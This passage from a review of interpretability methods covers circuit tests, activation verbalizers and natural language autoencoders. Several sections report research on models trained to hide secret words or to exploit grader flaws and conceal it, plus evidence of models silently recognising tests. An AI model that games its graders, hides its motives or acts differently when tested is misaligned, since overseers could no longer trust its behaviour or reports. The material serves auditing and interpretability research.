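Shi and colleagues tested six circuits from earlier research. Two came from transformers that researchers had compiled from a program, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained models. One of these continues a repeated sequence (induction), one completes the documentation of a Python function (docstring), and two complete sentences like the ones about Anna and Ben (indirect object) and the war (greater-than).

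They ran three strict tests. The equivalence test requires that the circuit and the full model be equally likely to do better on a random example. The independence test requires that, once the circuit is removed, the performance of the remaining model be unrelated to that of the full model. The minimality test requires that removing any connection in the circuit have a larger effect than removing an irrelevant one that the researchers had added at random.

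| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test were the only ones from GPT-2 small, while the induction and docstring circuits came from toy transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on how well each circuit matched the model. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one.

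The published circuits were still much better than chance. The greater-than and indirect-object circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. However, these random circuits came from the same trained model, so the comparison can't show how well the same procedure would score on an untrained network.

The choice of ablation also affected the results. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from an altered sentence, removing the greater-than or indirect-object circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they replaced the activations with zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

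### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Finding many circuits would be less worrying if they were different samples of one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this can happen in language models. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for the task of copying a word from earlier in a sequence. The task varied only in how common the words were.

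Most of the variation between the circuits came from repeating the extraction with new examples. In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequency shared on average only 37% of their combined connections, but two circuits for words of the same frequency shared just 39%.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences between the circuits mattered. They added connections that appeared for only one frequency band to the core that all the circuits shared. This helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as it helped the original band. In the four larger models, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between bands also indicated that the internal representations were interchangeable.

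To check whether these tests could find real differences, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow two different rules. Direct ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference. The main result still covers only one simple copying task, with a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, and it doesn't rule out differences at particular word positions or within a component.

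They also found that a lenient form of ablation, used in many studies, can make circuits look much better than they are. It keeps all of a selected component's outgoing connections, including those outside the circuit. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

One circuit can also contain several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found a single circuit for a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. On a scale where 1 means a circuit fully matches the model, it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit for the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixture circuit's high scores therefore did not show that the model used one mechanism for both tasks.

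Circuits can also fail to transfer between variants of the same task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did. In one model, a circuit found for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

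The two studies are compatible, because changing how common the words are alters the input much less than rewriting the sentences does. In both, testing a circuit on new kinds of input was more informative than counting shared connections. Among Rai and colleagues' pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits transferred and 0.55 when only one did. Both studies looked for circuits only in trained models, so they help interpret differences between circuits but don't show whether a random network would get lower scores.

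## Language models that describe another model's activations

A verbalizer is a language model that describes the activations of another language model, the target, in ordinary sentences, so readers don't have to interpret its output as they would heat maps, latents or circuits. But language models can write convincing sentences about almost anything, and a verbalizer's description could come from the target's input text, from the verbalizer's own general knowledge, or from something the target has learned. Anyone with the prompt and a chatbot already has the text and the general knowledge, so a verbalizer is only worth using if it adds information about the target.

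### Patchscopes, LatentQA and activation oracles

Patchscopes is the simplest of these methods. Suppose the target has read "United States". The researcher copies its activation at the last token and inserts it into a separate run of a language model, the verbalizer, whose prompt asks for a country's currency without naming the country. The verbalizer then completes the prompt. If the verbalizer is a copy of the target, the method needs no training.

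In LatentQA, researchers train the verbalizer on activations paired with questions and answers. The activations might come from a conversation in which the target had hidden instructions to talk like a pirate, and the question might be about the assistant's tone. One training method, latent interpretation tuning (LIT), gives the verbalizer the activations of every token in the text.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a wider mix of about a million examples. Some were questions about hidden instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some asked for the 1 to 20 tokens before or after the activations. They add each activation v from the target to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token:

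h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula adds a vector with the direction of the target's vector v and the length of the oracle's own activation h. If v is (3, 4) and h has length 10, for instance, it adds (6, 8).

The correct answers in this training mostly come from text the researchers could read, so a verbalizer can do well by working out what the text was and answering from it.

### A baseline that sees only the text

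*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tested whether a model needs the activations to do well on earlier evaluations. These evaluations covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. In the baseline, the same language model was given the original text and the question but no activations. These are the average accuracies.

| | Llama 3 | Ministral |
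|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On individual tasks with Llama 3, LIT beat the baseline at identifying athletes' sports and positions but did worse at naming the country a food comes from. Still, someone who saw only LIT's average of 0.64 could take it as a measure of what the target model knows, even though a model that never saw the activations scored the same.

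LIT must have used the activations despite the baseline's result, because it never saw the original text and had no other way to learn which country or athlete the question was about. To find out how much of the text the activations contain, the paper trained a separate model to reconstruct texts from them. An ordinary Llama 3 then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. Its average was again 0.64 when the reconstruction used one layer's activations for every token. Reconstructions from a single token's activation were much poorer.

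An activation oracle that reconstructs the text from the activations and answers from it can match one that actually reads the model's internal state, which makes oracles hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this a text-inversion confound.

### Facts about people who don't exist

The paper with the text-only baseline also includes a controlled test of whether a verbalizer uses its own knowledge or the target model's. The target was trained on biographies of invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. The verbalizer then had to name these attributes from the target's activations.

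In the first version, each person's attributes fitted the associations of their name, and LIT got the country right 72% of the time. When the paper shuffled the attributes between people, accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers also matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, because it was guessing from the names.

In the last version, the names and attributes were made up too, so guessing could not help. The table shows the average accuracy across the six attributes.

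| Who had learned the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0 | 0 |
| Both models | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The first row comes from a version with more possible answers. The other two rows had at most ten possible answers per attribute, so correct guesses account for part of the scores. Patchscopes also gets one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer, and any correct attempt counts.

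The target in the last row had never learned anything about these people, so it serves as a null model. Both methods scored at least as well on it as on a target that had learned about them. The score is therefore insensitive to the knowledge it is supposed to detect. The verbalizer still had to get the person's name from the target, but it supplied the rest of the information itself.

### Secret words

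To address the text-inversion problem, Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on information that never appears in the text. In their own shuffled version of the invented-people test, the target read only "My name is" and a name. Accuracy was about 14% on three open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer, and 35% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The 14% is low, but the target's own performance depended on the question format. It answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

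A second test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports a larger version of this test. Each target model came in twenty copies, and each copy hid a different word. All twenty copies read the same 100 prompts, and the oracle answered the same three questions about each. A verbalizer that used only the prompt would give the same answers for every copy, so it could be right at most one time in twenty, or 5%. Four oracles were right 17% to 65% of the time.

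This is very close to the randomisation test from the first section, with x fixed and f changing. The oracles pass it, but not at every layer. On one model, accuracy was 6% with activations from halfway through the network, barely above that 5% limit, and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through.

Even the best oracle was wrong about a third of the time, and its tone doesn't show which answers are wrong. Torrielli and colleagues asked the oracles to state their confidence as a number, but the numbers were not a useful guide to accuracy. One oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Asking the same question twenty times was more informative, since the right answer came back in 75% of the samples and the wrong one in only 10%.

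### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions and answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two language models. The verbalizer, AV, turns an activation h into a short text z. The reconstructor, AR, reads only z and tries to rebuild h. Training minimises the average squared error:

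L = E‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is a text written by AV(h)

Both parts start as copies of the target, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. Training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses which features a language model would be using to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. The main training then repeats four steps:

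1. Collect a batch of activations from the target as it reads ordinary text.
2. Let the verbalizer write descriptions of them.
3. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce its squared error on these descriptions.
4. Adjust the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with −‖h − AR(z)‖² as the reward, so that descriptions that led to better reconstructions become more likely.

A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. The score is explained variance, which is also used to score sparse autoencoders. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

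The loss doesn't require z to be true, or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers eventually wrote garbled text while explained variance rose. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation. Text can do this without describing the activation accurately, just as friends can use the nickname "Tiny" to identify a very tall man.

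### Anthropic's account of false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call confabulation. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the text did not mention. They had another model check such claims against the text and found false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training.

Claims in the descriptions about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the subject. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to test individual claims.

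Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, gives the same warning. It adds that errors about the text are easy to catch, but errors about the model's reasoning are harder to verify because there is nothing to compare them with. Anthropic's researchers therefore read NLA output for its themes and try to confirm findings by other methods.

### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

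An NLA's main training removes some of what the warm start puts in, according to an experiment on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B that changed only the warm start. In one version, the researchers added a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed to each of Claude's guesses. The main training removed it within 100 of 780 steps. In a second version, Claude wrote a love of Carthage into its descriptions, and after 200 steps only 0.6% of the NLA's texts still mentioned the city. Descriptions have a length limit, and words that are the same for every activation take up space without helping the reconstructor.

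It did not remove falsehoods that varied with the text. In a third version, Claude wrote descriptions that were related to each snippet but false. The resulting NLA explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for one with a normal warm start. A judge model rated 99.3% of the NLA's claims about the text as false.

The normal NLA was not very accurate either. The share of its claims that were true fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training, while its reconstruction improved. Both NLAs usually quoted the last token correctly, and the reconstructor may get most of the information it uses from that token and the general theme. The experiment used one small model and little data, but it shows that an NLA's score can barely depend on whether its sentences are true.

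Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in a released NLA for the same model by replacing one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. It did for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound, because the method also missed most cases in a control where the activation was known to contain the information. The reconstruction score changed little when he paraphrased the text but fell sharply when he masked the content words, which suggests that it depends mainly on the text's gist.

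Dingeto also found private codes in small artificial tasks where he knew exactly what each activation contained. The verbalizer used false words that its own reconstructor had learned to rely on, and a separately trained reconstructor could make little use of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude NLAs and found little evidence of them. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the score.

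### More specific and less accurate

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs on three open models and tracked them through training. As reconstruction improved, the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support rose, as did the number of writing defects. Explained variance correlated with an index of the two at 0.78 to 0.96. This is worse than the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported for Claude models.

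The descriptions also became more informative about the particular text. Lek and colleagues paired texts that share most of their words, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge model then answered a question about one of the texts, such as "Who lent the book?", from a description of either that text or its partner. If the descriptions only repeated the topic, both would make the correct answer equally likely. Early in training, the right description typically made the correct answer about two to three times as likely as the partner's did. Within a few hundred steps, this rose to between three and eleven times.

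A description can therefore contain both more information and more false claims. Given only descriptions from four NLAs released by Anthropic, the judge answered 79% to 86% of classification questions correctly, yet more than three quarters of the descriptions' claims had no support in the text. The claims were checked only against the text, so a true claim about the model's internal state could count as unsupported.

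Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor producing a single best guess, which means the best achievable score depends only on the average of the activations that fit a description. Suppose an activation could point north, south, east or west, and the description narrows this down to north or south. The average is zero before and after, so this useful description earns no extra reward.

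Flow-NLA, an alternative to the standard NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy points roughly north-east, the description is now enough to determine the activation's direction. In the table, "standard" refers to the NLA retrained for the Flow-NLA paper.

| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification, standard | Classification, Flow-NLA |
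|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The descriptions made fewer false claims and remained about as useful, so better reconstruction need not reduce accuracy as much as it does in the standard recipe. Most claims were still unsupported.

### Steering with edited descriptions

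Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLA descriptions are related to what the target does next. The target, Claude Opus 4.6, was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words throughout the description, then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two outputs to the target's activation. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended.

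Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the change might simply have promoted the word "mouse", whether or not the original description was right. They partly address this with a second experiment, in which the target's instructions rewarded even numbers and a user asked it for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, although the edit didn't name the answer it produced. A change in a random direction had less effect. Šekrst and Geld think this shows less than it seems to. The difference between the two reconstructions carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The state could be a belief about rewards or just a representation of the instructions, since both would respond in the same way. The effect was also fragile, and the setup did not seem to work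 through Anthropic's public interface.

A similar dispute concerns whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of responses were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's output never expressed suspicion of being tested. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%. But test questions are often recognizable as tests, so a judge who read only the prompt might flag many of them too.

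Changing the activations directly gives better evidence. When the researchers pushed them towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, the NLA mentioned testing more or less often, including on evaluations where the model itself never mentioned being tested. So the verbalizer does respond to that direction. Šekrst and Geld object that the direction might represent that a prompt looks artificial, rather than a belief about being tested, and none of these experiments rules that out.

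### Finding a hidden motive

The best practical result for NLAs comes from an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers, for example by putting chocolate into recipes, and to hide this. An AI auditor had to find the common motive behind dozens of such habits. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data, and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

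The motive was not in the prompts, so a summary of the text could not have revealed it. But this NLA started as a copy of the altered model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that its weights already contained implicit knowledge of the documents behind the motive. Verbalizers answered from this kind of knowledge in the test with invented people. This may not matter much to an auditor, since the knowledge comes from the altered model either way, but it matters for the claim that the NLA read the motive from an activation. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help show whether the motive came from the activations or from the verbalizer's weights. There is some indirect evidence that the activations matter, because NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the grading system.

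### CHIVE: predicting behaviour from more than the prompt

Auditing games use behaviour that researchers have implanted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked whether verbalizers help explain behaviour that arises naturally. Their system, CHIVE, looks for odd responses to real prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. CHIVE traced the error to the names of the function's inputs. When it changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

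Each experiment tests a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour, and the measured result shows whether it is true. A separate language model, the predictor, reads the conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some runs it can also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the predictor's scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means that every true claim ranks above every false one.

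| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. More tool calls and automatic prompt tuning made no difference, and the results on a second target model were similar.

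The predictors did use what the tools returned. In one case, Gemma had misread a piece of decompiled code, and the predictor had to estimate whether it would make the same mistake without the surrounding decompiler output. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned decompilers, so the predictor correctly raised its estimated probability of the same mistake from 0.25 to 0.72. In another case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default setting didn't matter. Across the whole test, such gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

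The descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but an explicit statement that one caused the other appeared for only 0.6% of the true claims examined. Implanted behaviour is easier to find because it shows up as something odd that isn't in the prompt, such as a secret word, whereas the predictor already has access to a cause that is in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for suggesting hypotheses. One NLA investigation led them to faulty training data that explained why Claude sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Karvonen and colleagues described this case and three others to two older Claude models without giving the causes. In every case, the cause the NLA suggested was among the models' first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have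 made guessing easier. Even so, the published cases are weak evidence that researchers needed an NLA to think of these causes.

CHIVE has limits as a test. Someone who can edit the prompt and see what changes doesn't need a prediction, and verbalizers may be more useful where that experiment is impossible. Nobody knows how high a perfect tool would score. But *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) also found that improving the reconstruction of activations doesn't necessarily improve the reconstruction of behaviour, so a higher NLA score doesn't guarantee better predictions.

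### Two separate faults

The secret-word test gives the firmest evidence that a verbalizer's output can depend on what the target has learned. The auditing game also supports this, though the information may not have come from the activations. For most other output, the evidence shows only that it depends on the activation. For example, Lek and colleagues' descriptions became better at distinguishing a book lent by Alice from one lent by Bob, but the text states who lent the book, and an untrained network's activations may well preserve that information too.

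That also leaves open how far the NLA's reconstruction score depends on the explained model's training. The score does depend on the activation, since a description of a different text leads to a poor reconstruction. But if random layers preserve the text, an NLA trained on a randomly initialised network might also score well. Comparing the scores for the trained and random networks would test whether the method is insensitive to the model. The warm start with false descriptions instead tested whether the score depends on the descriptions being true.

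Correcting an explainer's false claims would not make it sensitive to the target model, or vice versa. An NLA that summarised every prompt perfectly would make no false claims about the text, but it would add nothing for someone who had read the prompt. An oracle that names a secret word correctly one time in five is usually wrong, but its answers depend on something only the target model has learned.

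## What the cases share and where they differ

The six kinds of method work very differently, and the table compares the main failure of each. Causal alignments and circuits have separate rows because they failed differently.

| Method | What stayed the same | Where the readable structure came from | Comparison that exposed it | What was insensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | The outline of the object | Edges in the image, which local filters preserve | The same network with random weights | Output |
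| Attention weights | The predictions, under very different attention | Word vectors that each carry much of the text | Shuffled, equal or retrained attention | Neither, on the evidence so far |
| Probes | Accuracy | Word vectors, and memorising by the probe | Untrained networks and random labels | Score |
| Sparse autoencoders | Auto-interpretability score | Individual words and the statistics of language | Transformers with random weights | Score |
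| Causal alignments | Interchange intervention accuracy | The alignment map | Untrained language models | Score |
| Circuits | Match with the full network | Redundant pathways | A search through every circuit in a tiny network | Probably the score, but few studies have tested it |
| Verbalizers | Accuracy on questions about the target | The input text and the verbalizer's own knowledge | A model that saw only the text, and a target that had never learned the facts | Score |

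Only saliency maps had clearly insensitive output, but the last column makes the other methods look better than they are. A probe's explanation is little more than its accuracy. In a causal alignment, researchers choose the algorithm in advance, so only the score can differ between networks. If the score is insensitive, these two methods provide little other information about the network. An autoencoder's latents or a verbalizer's sentences can still differ between networks when the score does not.

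### Structure from the input

The outline of a bird, a latent for the word "Stark" and a verbalizer's summary of a prompt all describe something that was already in the input. Much of the geographic information that a probe appears to find was also in the input, because the word vectors contain it.

If these methods fail because the input already contains the answer, they should do better when it doesn't. The results roughly fit this prediction. Autoencoders found far more structure in trained chess models than in random ones, and activation oracles could name secret words that never appeared in the prompt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests a similar check for probes, using a task whose answer a linear probe can't read from the word vectors.

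The input doesn't explain all of these results. The sentences about Anna and Ben contain the names in order, but something still has to determine which pattern a sentence follows and make the network's answer depend on it. An untrained Pythia model can't do that, yet its alignment was perfect. Verbalizers also named the favourite foods of invented people, although the input didn't contain them.

### Structure from the architecture

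A single random filter can make edges appear in a gradient map, and a causal mask shifts traced attention towards early words. Architecture also explains why random layers preserve so much of the input. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely gives every input a different activation.

The architecture mostly matters because it carries information about the input into the explanation. When Heap and colleagues kept the architecture but replaced the word vectors with fresh noise, the latents' descriptions stopped working. Architecture also can't explain why a verbalizer does as well on a target model that never learned the facts as on one that did.

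### Structure from the explainer

Some explainers are powerful enough to supply an explanation's content themselves instead of drawing it from the model. A large probe memorised random labels, a flexible alignment map gave untrained models a perfect score, and verbalizers generated answers from information stored in their own weights. Saliency maps must fail for a different reason, because those methods have no trained parts that could store an answer.

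According to Sutter and colleagues, the dispute over how powerful a probe should be was never resolved. At least one study has applied Hewitt and Liang's control for memorisation to causal alignments.

Even linear maps can add content of their own to an explanation. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a map can connect two directions that are unrelated in the network, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that steers the output.

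Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The model never uses the first, which is −2 if the subject of the sentence is a man and 2 if it is a woman. The second is −1 for a singular subject, and the model writes a plural verb if this number is above zero. "The man" is then (−2, −1) and "the woman" is (2, −1).

Now suppose the alignment map treats the diagonal between the two numbers as the feature to swap. Moving the woman's value on that diagonal into the man's activation adds 2 to both numbers, which gives (0, 1). The model now writes "the man are". Only the map connected gender to the verb, but a researcher could conclude that gender controls the verb.

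Sutter and colleagues found such a feature in Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates. Swapping the subject's gender shifted the model towards a singular or plural verb, even on sentences they hadn't used to train the map. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

That rule for English is implausible, so they also tested a plausible one. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store a "carry the one" variable, as a recent interpretability benchmark suggests. Using their map, they found a feature that controlled the tens digit as this variable should. But when they deleted the two dimensions the map used, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. They acknowledge that other components may have compensated for the loss, but the result is still fairly strong evidence that the model wasn't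 using the feature to add.

### Scores that measure something else

Several scores can be high without any learning. Auto-interpretability measures whether a description predicts a latent's activity, and circuit error doesn't depend on whether the network's answers are correct. A natural language autoencoder scored nearly as well after a warm start with false descriptions as after a normal warm start.

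An inadequate score explains why nobody noticed a problem, but not where the readable structure came from. It also doesn't account for guided backpropagation, because people found its maps convincing without any score, unless we count a viewer's impression as one.

Two causes together best account for most of the insensitive scores in the table. Some of the explanation's content came from something other than what the model had learned, and that content raised the score. This account doesn't fit attention weights or the many circuits in trained networks, where the problem is that several explanations work equally well.

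### The argument from identifiability

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the failures have a deeper cause in common. It separates four problems that people often group together as "fragility":

- Estimation error means that the result varies with the data or the random seed, or that researchers skipped a statistical correction. The dead salmon is an example.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
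- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim means that researchers measured one thing and reported another. For example, they show that a probe can read a concept and claim that the network computes it.

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and null models with much of the mismatch. The paper considers non-identifiability the root of the trouble, and defines it by treating an explanation e as a simpler model that answers questions about the network. A question might be what the network would output if we set one activation to 1. The explanation's error is

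L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The task is identifiable if only one permitted explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore. Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case, equal to 1 − L(e) when the questions are swaps and D counts wrong answers. If some explanations answer every question perfectly, adding questions can only rule some of them out, and removing questions can only let more in.

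A network can have a very large number of perfect explanations. In the tiny XOR network that Méloux and colleagues searched, 85 circuits matched the network perfectly. Each had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. A realistic network has more neurons and many more tasks, so we can't tell from these results which effect would be stronger.

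*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of non-identifiability. Underspecification means the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations. It mainly affects methods that predict or correlate, such as probes, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, and the main remedy is to permit fewer kinds of explanation, for example by using a simpler probe. Overdetermination means the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour. It mainly affects causal methods, and the main remedy is to test the network further with targeted interventions.

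Overdetermination can mislead researchers even if every measurement is correct, because a large effect from changing one component doesn't show that the mechanism is located only there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a component that retrieves facts about Paris. Researchers may find it and still not know whether it is sufficient or one of several mechanisms working together.

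Non-identifiability explains the problems with attention weights, circuits and flexible alignment maps well, but it fits saliency maps less well. Guided backpropagation gives one definite map for each network and image, but very different networks get the same map. That looks more like a mismatch between measurement and claim, as do many of the probing results. Calling non-identifiability the common cause therefore seems too strong, even by the paper's own classification.

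Sutter and colleagues also point out that an alignment could be uniquely identifiable and still be parasitic, resting on a connection that the network never uses. Recovering the one true algorithm requires identifiability, but identifiability isn't sufficient.

### Impossibility results for feature attribution

Conversely, one explanation can fit models that behave differently. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this happens with some of the most popular methods for scoring input features.

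Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

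Suppose a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Completeness then fixes the feature's score at f(1) − f(0). Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. Model B's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Both models give the feature a score of 1, but near the input, increasing the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. If the feature were income, a loan applicant who saw only the score couldn't tell whether a higher income would help.

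The theorem has two conditions. The feature must be able to vary around the input, and the baseline must include values outside the range that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere, which moderately large ReLU networks can do. Then, for any rule that uses only the feature's score to choose between two local behaviours,

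sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where these are the rule's worst-case rates of recognising each behaviour correctly. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule can guarantee better than guessing.

This result covers the worst case, and trained networks might be easier. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well explanation methods predicted whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

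*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* summarises the theorem as covering all attribution methods, which is too broad. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it always shows whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the changes are small enough. For larger changes, they recommend evaluating the model directly. If the model has a limited rate of change, about 20,000 evaluations would detect a response to a ten-pixel watermark over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

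Grouping features may also help avoid the problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but also shows that scoring features in groups can succeed where scoring them individually fails.

The scores from SHAP and integrated gradients do depend on the model, but partly on its behaviour at a baseline that may be far from the input. A method could therefore pass a randomisation test and still not help answer the user's question.

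### Would better methods be enough?

A sceptic could argue that these are separate bad methods that better ones will replace, rather than examples of a common problem. The table gives this view some support. Guided backpropagation fails because of a particular rule for discarding negative gradients, and fixing that rule would not help with a verbalizer that answers from its own knowledge. Some improvements have also worked, such as measuring a probe's description length as well as its accuracy.

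*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many of these fixes are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. Simpler probes and random baselines, for instance, rest on ideas that apply to other methods too. Both views can be right, because the faults need separate repairs, but a comparison with a suitable null model can expose many of them before anyone knows the cause.

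### Can simplicity choose the right explanation?

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits. The same preference helps rule out extravagant explanations among the thousands of circuits or algorithms available, though it may not leave only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts simplicity as a legitimate way to narrow the choice.

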